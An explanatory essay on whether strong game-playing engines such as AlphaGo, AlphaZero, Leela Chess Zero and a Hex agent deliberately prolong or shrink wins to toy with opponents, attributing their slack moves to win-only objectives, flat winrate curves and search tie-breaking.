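# Do strong game-playing AIs toy with opponents once a win is certain?

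## How game engines choose a move, and what "toying" would mean

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. The strongest engines have been much better than any human player for years. Yet when they are winning, they sometimes play moves that a human expert would call pointless: they give back points, shuffle a piece back and forth, or pass over a quick finish and win much later. Spectators have called this mockery, or play. An engine toys with its opponent only if it chooses a slower or more humiliating win because that win is slower or more humiliating. To judge whether that ever happens, we need to know how an engine chooses a move.

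*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of chess under altered rules, contains a good example of this behaviour. AlphaZero, an engine from the company DeepMind, played both sides of a game in which stalemate (leaving the opponent with no legal move, though not in check) counted as a win instead of a draw. After 55 moves White had a queen, a rook and a far-advanced pawn, and was clearly winning. The commentary calls a rook check on the edge of the board "good and tempting", but AlphaZero moved the rook elsewhere and didn't give checkmate until move 112. By move 90 Black had only a king left, while White had a rook and a pawn two steps from becoming a queen, with nothing to stop it. White instead made three rook moves while the black king walked over and captured the pawn, then took another twenty moves to give mate with the rook. The commentary says "a win is a win!" and explains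 that AlphaZero aims only at the end result.

AlphaZero was playing itself, so it had no other player to mock. It also had about a minute for each move, so it was not rushed. But the altered rule makes carelessness less risky than in ordinary chess, because a winning side cannot spoil its win by stalemate.

### Search plus evaluation

Conventional chess engines search through possible moves and replies, and evaluate the positions they reach by giving each one a number. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free chess engine, evaluated positions in 2016. It measured features that programmers had chosen by hand, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results.

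The search then applied minimax, the assumption that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −1 to the engine, and move B allows replies worth +1 and +0.5. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the engine, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5, and the engine plays B. Alpha-beta pruning skips replies that cannot change this choice. If the engine has already scored B at +0.5, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, without examining the other reply. For positions with very few pieces, the engine could skip the search and look up the position in a tablebase, a database that gives the exact result of every such position.

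Stockfish has since removed its handcrafted evaluation and now evaluates positions only with neural networks, a change its developers' notes date to version 16.1. The developers have kept strengthening the network through version 19, released in 2026, and report a gain of up to 44 Elo points (the standard rating scale) over version 18. A score of +1.0 used to mean an advantage of one pawn, but it now corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, according to the Stockfish documentation.

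The older method of scoring a position by adding up material is relevant to toying because the score keeps rising as the lead grows. It therefore rewards an engine for taking another piece when it is already winning, unlike the scoring used by AlphaGo and its successors.

### Policy, value and Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go offers about 250 legal moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns, far too many for exhaustive search, and nobody had found a good way to write an evaluation by hand. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the two neural networks AlphaGo used instead. The policy network proposes likely moves before any search. It learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and on games held back for testing it picked the expert's move 57% of the time.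 The value network estimates the winrate, the chance of winning from a given position.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks into one with two outputs and trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its search in full. The method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of future positions in repeated passes. Each pass starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network then estimates that position's value and gives a probability for each legal move. The pass carries the value back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes for each move of its training games, in roughly 0.4 seconds.

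On the way down, each pass takes the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value returned by earlier passes through the move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a Q of 0.98 is a winrate of 0.99. P is the probability that the policy output gave the move before any search. n is the number of passes through this move, and N is the total number through all moves from this position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration; AlphaGo used 5 in its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have been searched little, and it shrinks as n grows.

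This example uses invented numbers for a won position after 100 passes, with c set to 2 to keep the arithmetic easy. Move A wins in a few moves, move B wins slowly, and move C gives the opponent a chance to recover.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the quick win | 0.98 | 0.20 | 24 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| B, the slow win | 0.97 | 0.70 | 74 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| C, the blunder | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

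The next pass goes to B. If the search stopped here, the engine would also play B, the slow win, even though the quick win has the better average. This is because AlphaGo and its successors play the move with the most visits in competition. The original AlphaGo team preferred visit counts to averages because a few outlying evaluations affect them less.

More searching would correct this only slowly. If the averages stayed as they are, B would still have about 1,170 of the visits after 1,600 passes. A would catch up only after 40,000 passes, when the difference between the two bonuses (2/√N at equal visits) has fallen to 0.01, the difference between the averages. In practice A might never catch up, because if both moves win by force, deeper search pushes both averages towards 1, the gap closes, and P still determines which move gets more visits.

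P then acts as a tie-break between moves that the engine's objective rates as equal. It reflects which moves the search tended to visit in training, and may have nothing to do with B being slow.

### What the training rewards, and what the network receives

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its main training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After each game, the program labeled every position with the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusted the network to reduce two errors. One is (z − v)², the squared difference between the result and the network's value v. The other measures how far the network's policy output is from the distribution of visits in the search.

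Neither term includes the winning margin in Go, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty both give z = +1. In chess, where AlphaZero used the same scheme with 0 for a draw, mate on move 60 and mate on move 112 are worth the same. The policy error trains the network to copy the search. If the search happens to favour a quiet move when every move wins, the next version of the policy network will tend to propose that move more often.

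An engine can delay a win only so long without penalty. In AlphaZero's training, chess games that exceeded a maximum length counted as draws, even if one side was winning.

Neither AlphaGo Zero nor the chess version of AlphaZero received any input that identified the opponent or gave a rating. AlphaGo Zero's network received seventeen board-sized grids: eight for the positions of its own stones now and over the previous seven steps, eight for the opponent's stones, and one for whose turn it was. The chess version of AlphaZero received current and recent piece positions, repetitions, castling rights, the move number and a count of moves without progress.

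AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself, so it had little chance to learn how an amateur plays in a lost position, and its reward offered nothing extra for treating such a player differently. A network could in principle learn to recognise a weak player from weak recent moves.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a chess position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw with a pawn move. A grandmaster who studied the position thought this was the wrong choice in practice, since other moves also held the draw without risk and gave White chances to go wrong. AlphaZero considered only the result, so it valued all the drawing moves equally, however hard they were for a human to answer. A player who enjoyed making an opponent suffer would surely have kept the game going. Here the focus on the result ended the game early, whereas it made the 112-move game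 longer.

### Indifference, mistake and preference

An odd move in a won game can have three different causes. The engine may be indifferent, because several moves win, its objective rates them as equal, and something irrelevant breaks the tie. It may wrongly evaluate a move as winning. Or it may prefer a slower or crueller win for its own sake, and only this would be toying.

People who build these programs usually attribute this behavior to indifference. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) explains that a learner whose reward does not distinguish between kinds of win has no explicit incentive to win by more or finish sooner, so once victory is assured it often plays moves that humans see as clearly inferior. This explanation makes testable predictions. Slack moves, which give up points or time without changing who wins, should appear where many moves win but not where only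 one does. They should barely lower the winrate and should not depend on the opponent. If programmers add margin or speed to the objective, slack moves should disappear.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested AlphaZero on positions in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, where it had to find particular moves or lose. By the end of training, it could find them. This fits indifference, though any competent player would pass the same test.

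Unlike toying, a mistake changes the result, and finding one requires perfect play to compare with. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases, which record perfect play, to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, in chess endings with three and four pieces. It counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct. With 400 search passes a move, the stronger of the two networks tested made no mistakes with three pieces on the board. With a king and a pawn on each side, it made 423 mistakes in about 4.7 million positions.

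One of their cases resembles the worked example above, except that the favoured move was bad. Two king moves won and a third only drew. The network gave the drawing move both the highest probability (0.32, against 0.28 for the higher-ranked winning move) and the highest value (0.91 against 0.85), and the search needed about 12,000 passes to correct this. We would expect a mistake to fade as the search deepens, but a preference for the wrong move would have no reason to.

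Mistakes can also be far more common than in Leela's endgames. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested a plain AlphaZero on a game whose perfect moves can be calculated mathematically. In sample games on square boards, AlphaZero found the perfect move on every turn when it had a winning position. It matched perfect play only 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. It gave away won positions early in the game and became reliable only near the end. An engine's strong results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that an odd move is deliberate.

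Preference requires more than either of these. The engine would have to choose slow or humiliating wins more often than its tie-breaks alone would explain, and keep doing so when it searched longer. The clearest sign would be the engine accepting a slightly lower winrate to get a longer game. If cruelty were the point, the behaviour should also vary with the opponent. Something in the objective or the training would have to reward all this, and formal definitions of intention make the test more precise. An engine that takes the slower win because it estimates that win is safer is not toying, even if it looks that way to the opponent.

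Suppose a position has thirty winning moves and one of them is checkmate. An engine that broke the tie at random would pass over the mate 29 times out of 30, and it would look as if it were avoiding the finish. Slow wins are more numerous than fast ones, so AlphaZero's 112-move game is poor evidence of a preference for slow wins, especially since AlphaZero lost it.

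## Why Go programs give away points when they are ahead

A Go program that plays inefficiently in a won game usually loses points rather than time, so its final margin shrinks. The best-known case is AlphaGo's first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. AlphaGo played White, so it received a komi of 7.5 points to make up for moving second, and it won by half a point, the smallest margin possible.

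AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by only half a point, but people watching at the time didn't think the game was close. The American Go E-Journal reported that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf tweeted that Ke Jie never seemed to have a real chance. If they were right, AlphaGo probably gave up most of a larger lead.

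### Did AlphaGo choose to win by half a point?

Ke Jie made no such accusation on the day. DeepMind's press release for the game, *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017), quotes him on a cut that had shocked him and on how strong AlphaGo was, though a press release from the winning side is an unlikely place for a complaint. Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen the next day, came closer when he wrote that AlphaGo "let Ke Jie get to a 0.5 point margin". But he was illustrating a suggestion from professional players that AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead, which describes a habit without attributing a motive.

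DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis explained the margin at the press conference after the game. He said AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning, not the size of the win, and therefore takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk", according to VentureBeat.

AlphaGo's other games are also evidence against the idea that it aimed for half-point wins. Ke Jie resigned the remaining two games of their match, and Lee Sedol resigned all four games he lost to AlphaGo in 2016. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a report on the 2016 match, puts Lee more than 10 points behind when he resigned the second game. A program that aimed to win by half a point would have had no reason to build a lead that large.

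Professionals resign when they are far behind, so the games that reach a final count tend to be close. Half-point wins therefore make up a larger share of these games than of all the games AlphaGo won.

### Slack moves and abandoned points

Observers began to puzzle over AlphaGo's relaxed moves during its match against Lee. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional (9-dan is the top rank), called AlphaGo's move 80 in the first game "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing possibilities Lee might later exploit. He didn't have AlphaGo's evaluation of the move, so this was a guess.

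Move 167 of the second game looked just as careless. Lee had threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top of the board, and AlphaGo took points in the centre instead of defending. According to American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident of winning since the midway point, although the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. But *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016) treats the move as an exchange, since a point is worth the same anywhere on the board. It doesn't suggest that AlphaGo lost by the exchange, so the move is weak evidence that AlphaGo gave anything away.

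AlphaGo's games against itself are better evidence. Redmond analysed a set of them in a video series. By one viewer's account, he often found that the winning side was a point or two ahead with about twenty moves left, then played enough poor moves to win by only half a point, but never lost the game this way. Redmond attributed this to AlphaGo's objective, which is to win by any margin.

Redmond found a much larger loss of points in the tenth of these games. At move 113, White was leading and a peaceful endgame seemed likely. By move 121, White had given away about 20 points in an unexpected trade, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 10 (Part 2)* (2017). He called the result a "wildly dangerous" middle game, with ten groups of stones in danger.

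### How the winrate flattens

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a simple formula that shows how a program can lose points without its winrate changing much. They built a Go program, also called SAI, that models the winrate as an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Slightly simplified, the formula is

winrate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · lead))

The lead is the number of points by which the player expects to win, including komi, and it is negative for a player who is behind. β measures how reliable that estimate is, so it is small when much of the game remains and large when the board is nearly settled. AlphaGo did not use this formula, since its value network produced a winrate directly. But any winrate has to level off as it approaches 0 or 1, and the formula shows the consequences.

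This table gives the winrate that a player loses when the lead changes, for three values of β chosen for illustration.

| Change in lead | Much still to play (β = 0.2) | Later (β = 1) | Almost settled (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From +10 to +6 | 0.11 | 0.0024 | under 0.0001 |
| From +2.5 to +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | under 0.0001 |
| From +2 to −2 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| From −6 to −10 | 0.11 | 0.0024 | under 0.0001 |

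In the column for β = 1, a player who falls from 10 points ahead to 6 ahead loses about 0.0024 of winrate, or a quarter of a percentage point. A player who falls from 2 ahead to 2 behind loses 0.76. Both drops are four points, but the second reduces winrate by more than 300 times as much.

A β of 1 is plausible for the middle of a professional game. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the fifth game against Lee, Fan Hui gives AlphaGo's winrate at move 144 as 92%. The British Go Association reported that Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned at move 280. If the lead was already about that size at move 144, the formula gives a β of 0.98. This is only a rough check, because the winrate and the point margin come from different stages of the game.

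The table also suggests why programs tend to waste points late in the game. With β at 0.2, losing four points from a lead of 10 lowers the winrate by 11 percentage points, so a program that maximises winrate will defend those points. Later on, the same loss barely changes the winrate. In the last column, where almost nothing remains to be decided, even a half-point lead is practically a certain win.

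A perfect search would choose the better move even for a quarter of a percentage point of winrate, but AlphaGo's search may not. In the previous section's worked example, a slightly better move needed 40,000 passes to catch up. The difference here is about half as large (0.0024 of winrate is 0.0049 on the scale from −1 to +1), so with the same probabilities the better move would need about 170,000 passes. The value network's errors are probably larger than this difference anyway.

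Morandin and colleagues trace AlphaGo's inferior moves when ahead to its win-or-lose reward, and cite moves 210 and 214 of one published game as examples. They compare the effect to the "vanishing gradient", a problem in training neural networks where the signal that should guide improvement shrinks to almost nothing.

The formula also shows how a margin can end at exactly half a point without anyone aiming for it. Suppose White leads by 6.5 points near the end, and every remaining exchange is easy to calculate. Three moves that each waste 2 points would cut the lead to 4.5, then 2.5, then 0.5, and White would still be certain to win. A fourth would lose the game by 1.5 points and drop the winrate from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the search rejects it. A human opponent like Ke Jie meanwhile takes every point on offer, so the lead can keep shrinking until it reaches half a point.

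This argument is weaker when AlphaGo plays itself. The bottom row of the table shows that the loser's winrate is just as flat, so the loser should waste points too, and the margin should sometimes grow. Redmond's half-point endings may partly reflect the selection effect again, because AlphaGo also resigns when it is losing badly, and those games end before the points are counted.

### Points for safety, or points for nothing

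Hassabis's answer combines two ideas that people often treat as one, that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and that it gives up points to reduce risk. The first can be true of a move without the second, because a program that maximises its chance of winning may also give up points and gain nothing in return.

The formula can represent both cases. Suppose one move leaves AlphaGo 10 points ahead in a messy position where β is 0.3, and another leaves it 4 points ahead in a quiet position where β is 1. The winrates are 0.953 and 0.982. AlphaGo should play the second move, which gives up 6 points for a safer win. A careful human player would often do the same.

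In the other case, β stays at 1 while the lead falls from 10 points to 6. The position is no safer, and the winrate drops slightly, by too little for the search to detect reliably. So a safety move should raise the winrate and make the position calmer, while an indifferent move should barely change the winrate and need not simplify the position.

This test is hard to apply to AlphaGo's famous moves because DeepMind reported winrates for only some of them. Move 80 of the first game against Lee would be a safety move if Kierulf guessed right. Move 100 of the fifth game fits better. Fan describes it as a solid jump to a nearby point and takes it as a sign that AlphaGo rated its position highly. The winrate was 84% at move 90 and 86% at move 106, so playing solidly didn't visibly hurt AlphaGo's chances. But Fan doesn't say how many points the move gave up, if any.

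Earlier in the same game, AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed a group of its own stones. Fan checked the data and found that the winrate had hardly moved. Indifference to losing points probably doesn't explain this, because the winrate had been only 56% at move 26 and was still just above 70% at move 68. At those winrates a few points matter a great deal, so the winrate should have fallen if the exchange had lost points for nothing.

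Fan thought the dead stones might have been useful, because they made a large move at the bottom of the board possible. Redmond, however, says in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that move 48, in the same fight, looked like a mistake, and the British Go Association reports that he estimated the loss at about 5 points. Either explanation is more plausible than indifference. An unchanged winrate is good evidence of indifference only when the game is already close to decided.

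The small losses at the end of the self-play games are the best examples of indifference. They came when little remained to play, they amounted to only a point or two, and the viewer who described them noticed that they didn't reduce the uncertainty. In its half-point win over Ke Jie, AlphaGo may have given up points for safety in the middle of the game and then lost a few more at the end for no reason. We would need AlphaGo's winrates for the whole game to know.

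Redmond's tenth game is the hardest to explain. A player who wants safety doesn't leave a peaceful endgame for a fight that puts ten groups in danger. Indifference to points doesn't fit easily either, because a 20-point loss that reopens the game should clearly lower the winrate, which the program maximises. AlphaGo may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly evaluated the trade as better for White than Redmond could see.

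### Raising the price of a win

One way to test indifference is to change the komi. If a program wastes points only because it doesn't need them, it should waste fewer when it needs more points to win. A short match in May 2019 between SAI and Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, was roughly such a test. They played on a small 9×9 board, and Morandin and colleagues set SAI to play only for the win, as AlphaGo did.

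SAI won the first game as White by 2.5 points with the usual komi of 7.5. Its evaluations suggest that it had been playing inferior moves since move 20. Under the match rules, its penalty then rose by 2 points after each win. SAI won with penalties of 2 and 4 points but lost with 6. It then changed colour, kept the 6-point penalty, and won by 1.5 points.

Morandin and colleagues put a fair komi at 7 points. Relative to that komi, SAI outplayed Oh by about 2 points in the first game and about 8 in the last. It had the same objective in both games, but in the last it had to be 6 points better to win.

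This is what indifference predicts, but five games are not many, and Oh's mistakes explain some of the difference. In the last game, SAI's estimate of its chances jumped from 33.8% to 64.7% after a single white move. In the first game, SAI's evaluations showed no significant mistake by Oh. So we can't tell how many of the extra points SAI had been giving up before and how many came from Oh's mistakes. A larger experiment would need many games at each komi. Other programs pursue the margin directly, and the later section on changed objectives compares SAI playing that way with a program that plays only to win.

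Giving away points can matter even when it barely changes the winrate. In Wuzhen, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that the new version could give the 2016 version a three-stone handicap (three extra stones on the board at the start). He warned that the same handicap might not apply against humans. Professional players suggested to Okun that the weaker version, starting far ahead, might play slowly and let the stronger one catch up.

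If they were right, the winrate estimate was too optimistic. A 10-point lead may be as good as a 20-point lead against an equal opponent, but a stronger opponent will win back some points later, so the extra ones matter. Training on games against itself does little to teach a program to allow for this. Giving away points can therefore make the program lose, which is a reason to doubt that it is toying with its opponent.

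### When the program is losing

The curve has the same shape at both ends. With β at 1, a player who falls from 6 points behind to 10 behind loses 0.0024 of winrate, the same as a player whose lead falls from 10 to 6. A program that is losing heavily therefore gains almost no winrate by reducing the margin. Morandin and colleagues say more generally that programs like AlphaGo play badly when the winrate is very low as well as when it is very high.

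AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee, the only one it lost, is an example. Lee played an unexpected move in the centre at move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and only realised its mistake at move 87. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he then clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

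The first part of this episode, up to move 87, was an ordinary misjudgment. Michael Redmond reviewed the game and concluded that move 78 shouldn't have worked (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020), which reviews the game using a later Go engine, KataGo, also concludes that AlphaGo could have kept a comfortable lead. AlphaGo missed the right reply while its value network still rated its position as good.

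AlphaGo's moves became much stranger after that. The British Go Association describes moves that seemed meant to test Lee but lost points when he answered them accurately. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. Each either lost points or used up a possibility that might have been useful later. AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180.

The flat curve explains why such moves barely lower AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances, but not why it chose them. Kierulf attributes the choice to the way Monte Carlo tree search averages its results. The search mostly explores the reply that refutes a threat, but it also tries some replies that ignore it. The threat succeeds in those lines, which raises the move's average.

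This can mislead a program. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quiet move has a winrate of 0.05, while a threat has a winrate of 0.03 if the opponent answers it and 0.95 if not. If 4% of the passes explore replies that ignore the threat, the threat's average is 0.96 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.067. The threat now looks better than the quiet move, although it is worse against anyone who sees the answer. Minimax would rate the threat at 0.03 because it assumes the best reply.

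A program that is ahead is much less likely to make the same error. If the quiet move has a winrate of 0.95, a threat that the opponent ignores can raise it by at most 0.05. With 0.93 for an answered threat and 0.99 for an ignored one, the average is about 0.932, which is below 0.95, so the program plays the quiet move. A program's moves can therefore differ when it is ahead and when it is behind, even though the curve is symmetrical. We should expect a winning program to waste points, and a losing one to waste points and also make hopeless threats.

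Mile Gu, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, gave a more charitable explanation at the time. In a post quoted by 9to5Google, he wrote that when every reasonable move probably loses, AlphaGo plays moves that reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one right reply. Human players do this too, and it can be good strategy if the reply is hard to find. Kierulf's examples looked foolish because they were easy to refute.

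People also described these moves in emotional terms. Kierulf, at least partly joking, wrote after AlphaGo won the second game that it just doesn't care, and after it lost the fourth wrote of its "petulance" and a "tantrum". AlphaGo had the same objective in both games. Different emotions seemed to fit because it was winning in one and losing in the other.

AlphaGo also threw away points when it was losing, which makes toying a less attractive explanation of the moves it played when it was ahead. Giving up points in a lost game can't humiliate an opponent, so those moves need a different explanation. It helps that a program's estimated chance of winning barely changes with the score when it is almost certain to win or lose, so it has little reason to protect points in either case. If we accept this explanation for the losing moves, we should already expect a winning program to waste points,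 whether or not it wants to mock its opponent.

This doesn't prove that toying never happens. A program could be indifferent to the score when it is losing and still prefer a humiliating win when it is ahead. The fourth game is also imperfect evidence, because Kierulf's search error probably contributed to the bad moves, and Hassabis didn't say how far the winrate fell at move 87. But indifference to the score would already lead a winning program to give points away, so evidence of toying would have to show something indifference doesn't explain, such as waste that depends on the opponent.

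## Why some engines take the long way to a certain win

If a chess engine's objective scores every win as 1, a win in 5 moves is worth the same as a win in 50. Chess has no winning margin, so such an engine wastes moves rather than points, as AlphaZero did in its 112-move game against itself.

Programmers can change this with a discount, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every move the engine takes to earn it. With a discount of 0.99, a win in 5 moves is worth 0.99⁵, or 0.951, and a win in 50 moves is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. An engine that maximised the discounted reward would take the quicker win whenever it found both.

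The engine would also take risks to finish sooner. If a loss counts as 0, a 64% chance of winning in 5 moves is worth 0.609, slightly more than a certain win in 50. The engine would therefore accept a 36% chance of losing to save 45 moves. With a gentler discount of 0.9999, a certain win is worth 0.9995 in 5 moves and 0.9950 in 50, so the engine would accept only a little under a 0.5% chance of losing. Programmers who only want their engine to win therefore have a reason to leave the discount out.

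### How the search settles a tie

In the first section's selection formula, Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n), c and √N are the same for every move. If every move also has the same average value Q, each pass goes to the move with the highest P / (1 + n), so the choice depends only on the policy network's probability P and the visit count n.

This keeps the visits roughly in proportion to P. In the first section's worked example, the slow win had a P of 0.70 and the quick win had 0.20. If the two had exactly equal values, the slow win would get about three and a half times as many visits. That ratio would be about the same after a hundred passes or a million, because more searching would find no difference in value between the moves.

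In practice the values are rarely equal. The value network might give one won position 0.985 and another 0.991, for reasons unrelated to how soon either game will end. Whether this difference matters depends on how strongly the policy network favours one of the moves. If two moves take nearly all the visits, the less favoured one overtakes the other in visits when its advantage in Q exceeds 2c/√N times the difference in P. The table below gives the required advantage on the scale from −1 to +1, with c again set to 2.

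| Passes | P differs by 0.50 | P differs by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

When the policy network strongly favours one move, that preference determines which move the engine plays, but when the network is nearly neutral, an error of a few thousandths in the value network can determine the move instead. Neither the preference nor the error has to be related to the length of the game.

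Training doesn't reliably correct this tendency either. The policy network learns to copy the search's visit counts, and when several moves are equally sure to win, those counts are already close to the network's own probabilities. A tendency toward slower or faster wins can therefore persist.

### A Hex program that passed over an immediate win

Lovering and colleagues found a clear example of this in Hex. Their AlphaZero agent played on a 9×9 board, and its training included no discount or other term that rewarded faster wins.

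In one position, Black could win immediately by playing cell B. Black could also play cell A to form a "bridge", which leaves two empty cells that would each complete the connection. If the opponent fills one, Black fills the other, so playing A also won by force, but one turn later. Lovering and colleagues ran the agent's search 100 times on this board, and in most of the runs it gave A a higher probability than B.

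B had a value of exactly 1, and A's value was also high. The agent is listed as searching only 64 nodes (positions) per move. If A's value was 0.99, then according to the table, B's advantage of 0.01 would be enough only if the policy network's probabilities for the two moves were within about 0.02 of each other. The Hex program's search may weigh the terms differently, but in such a small search, a slight preference in the policy network could easily outweigh the immediate win.

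The second position came from a game the agent played against itself. Black had three bridges, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge, so it was certain to win. Six cells would each have completed part of the connection. The agent sometimes played a seventh cell instead, which did almost nothing. Lovering and colleagues write that every possible move had a value above 0.99, though their figure caption says only that most were above 0.98. They continued the game from this position 100 times, and the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of them.

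In the other 51 continuations, Black completed its three bridges in three moves, the fewest possible. If the board had twelve empty cells, for example, and the opponent left the bridges alone, a player who chose cells at random would finish that quickly only 5% of the time. The agent probably did much better than chance, so it seems to have tended towards finishing, whereas a program that preferred long games should do worse than chance. But Lovering and colleagues chose this single position because it illustrated the problem, so 49% is not an estimate of how often the agent wastes moves in general.

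Lovering and colleagues also compared positions where the agent had to respond correctly or lose with similar positions where the opponent posed no such threat. The agent found the expected move less often without the threat, which they attribute to the agent taking longer routes to victory. This result fits the prediction that slack moves appear when many moves win. It is good evidence against simple incompetence, since the agent could find the moves when it needed them, but weaker evidence against toying, because a player who toyed with opponents would presumably also stop when in danger.

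Another test used "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. At the end of training, the agent still played in these cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it will waste a move when doing so doesn't change the outcome.

MoHex, an older Hex program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, would have played B in the first position. Like the agent, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but its programmers hard-coded it to connect the winning player's pieces. The agent was also a strong player, winning 92% of its games as Black against MoHex. Black always wins with perfect play, so the agent must have made mistakes in the games it lost. The two programs differ in many ways, but MoHex finishes directly because of an explicit rule, so we have little reason to interpret the agent's extra move as mockery.

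### Breaking the tie in favour of speed

A gentler remedy than MoHex's rule would be to reward shorter wins slightly during the search. Su (2019) proposed this for Leela Chess Zero in *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, a discussion on a computer chess forum. He thought the basic problem with pure MCTS was that it gives every winning line the same value. He suggested adding a bonus that grows as the win gets shorter, large enough to break ties but too small to affect the main evaluation.

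A single bonus cannot easily do both. Suppose a quick win earned an extra 0.001. If the policy network favoured the slow win by 0.50, as in the table, the search would need about four million passes before the bonus put the quick win ahead. The bonus would work much better as a rule for choosing between winning moves after the search had finished. The search would also have to reach the end of the game to determine which win was shorter. Leela's developers have since added a separate prediction of how many moves are left, which a later section covers.

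### Habits that favour quiet moves

The policy network can settle a tie, so it matters which moves it favours. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined a version of Leela's network whose 15 layers process a position in sequence. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer.

In 8,648 chess puzzles, a middle layer of the network had the correct first move but the final output did not. The solution ended in checkmate in 45.6% of these puzzles and involved a sacrifice in 87.3%. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

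The part of the network that estimates the result rated the position after the correct move above the one after the quiet move in 97.0% of the puzzles, so it generally did not rate the quiet moves as safer wins. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal activity to weaken its preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. This is good evidence that a learned habit of playing safely was overriding the solution.

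Each puzzle had one clearly best move, so these were mistakes by the policy network. Search could fix them. Sandmann and colleagues found that the search results used to train the network would put almost all their weight on the correct move. When every sensible move wins, though, search finds no difference in value that would override the policy network. If the network has the same tendency in those positions, search should not correct it, and the engine will tend to play quiet moves when it could finish the game. The puzzles don't test this, because the other moves in a puzzle are much worse than the best one.

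Such a habit would make the network consistently prefer slower wins, which might look like toying. But the same habit led it to pass over winning moves in puzzles where the alternatives were much worse, which a player trying to prolong a won game would have no reason to do.

### A chess network that couldn't settle on a win

Wasting moves is less risky in Hex than in chess. Hex stones never leave the board, so a 9×9 game lasts at most 81 moves, and it cannot end in a draw. In chess, pieces can move back and forth, and a player who fails to make progress may only draw.

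Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a chess network that could lose a win in this way (*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, 2024). They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rated every legal move and chose the highest-rated one, without searching any further.

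Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, such as mate in 3. Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced mate to a winning chance of 100%, which discarded the number of moves. They also divided winning chances into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained the network to predict the bin. Their formula converts any Stockfish score above about +13 to a winning chance in the top bin, which also contains every forced mate.

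The network gives each bin a probability and rates a move by the average. When several moves almost certainly belong in the top bin, their ratings differ only by the small probabilities given to lower bins. The engine has no separate policy network that would consistently favor one of these moves, so tiny prediction errors determine which one it plays.

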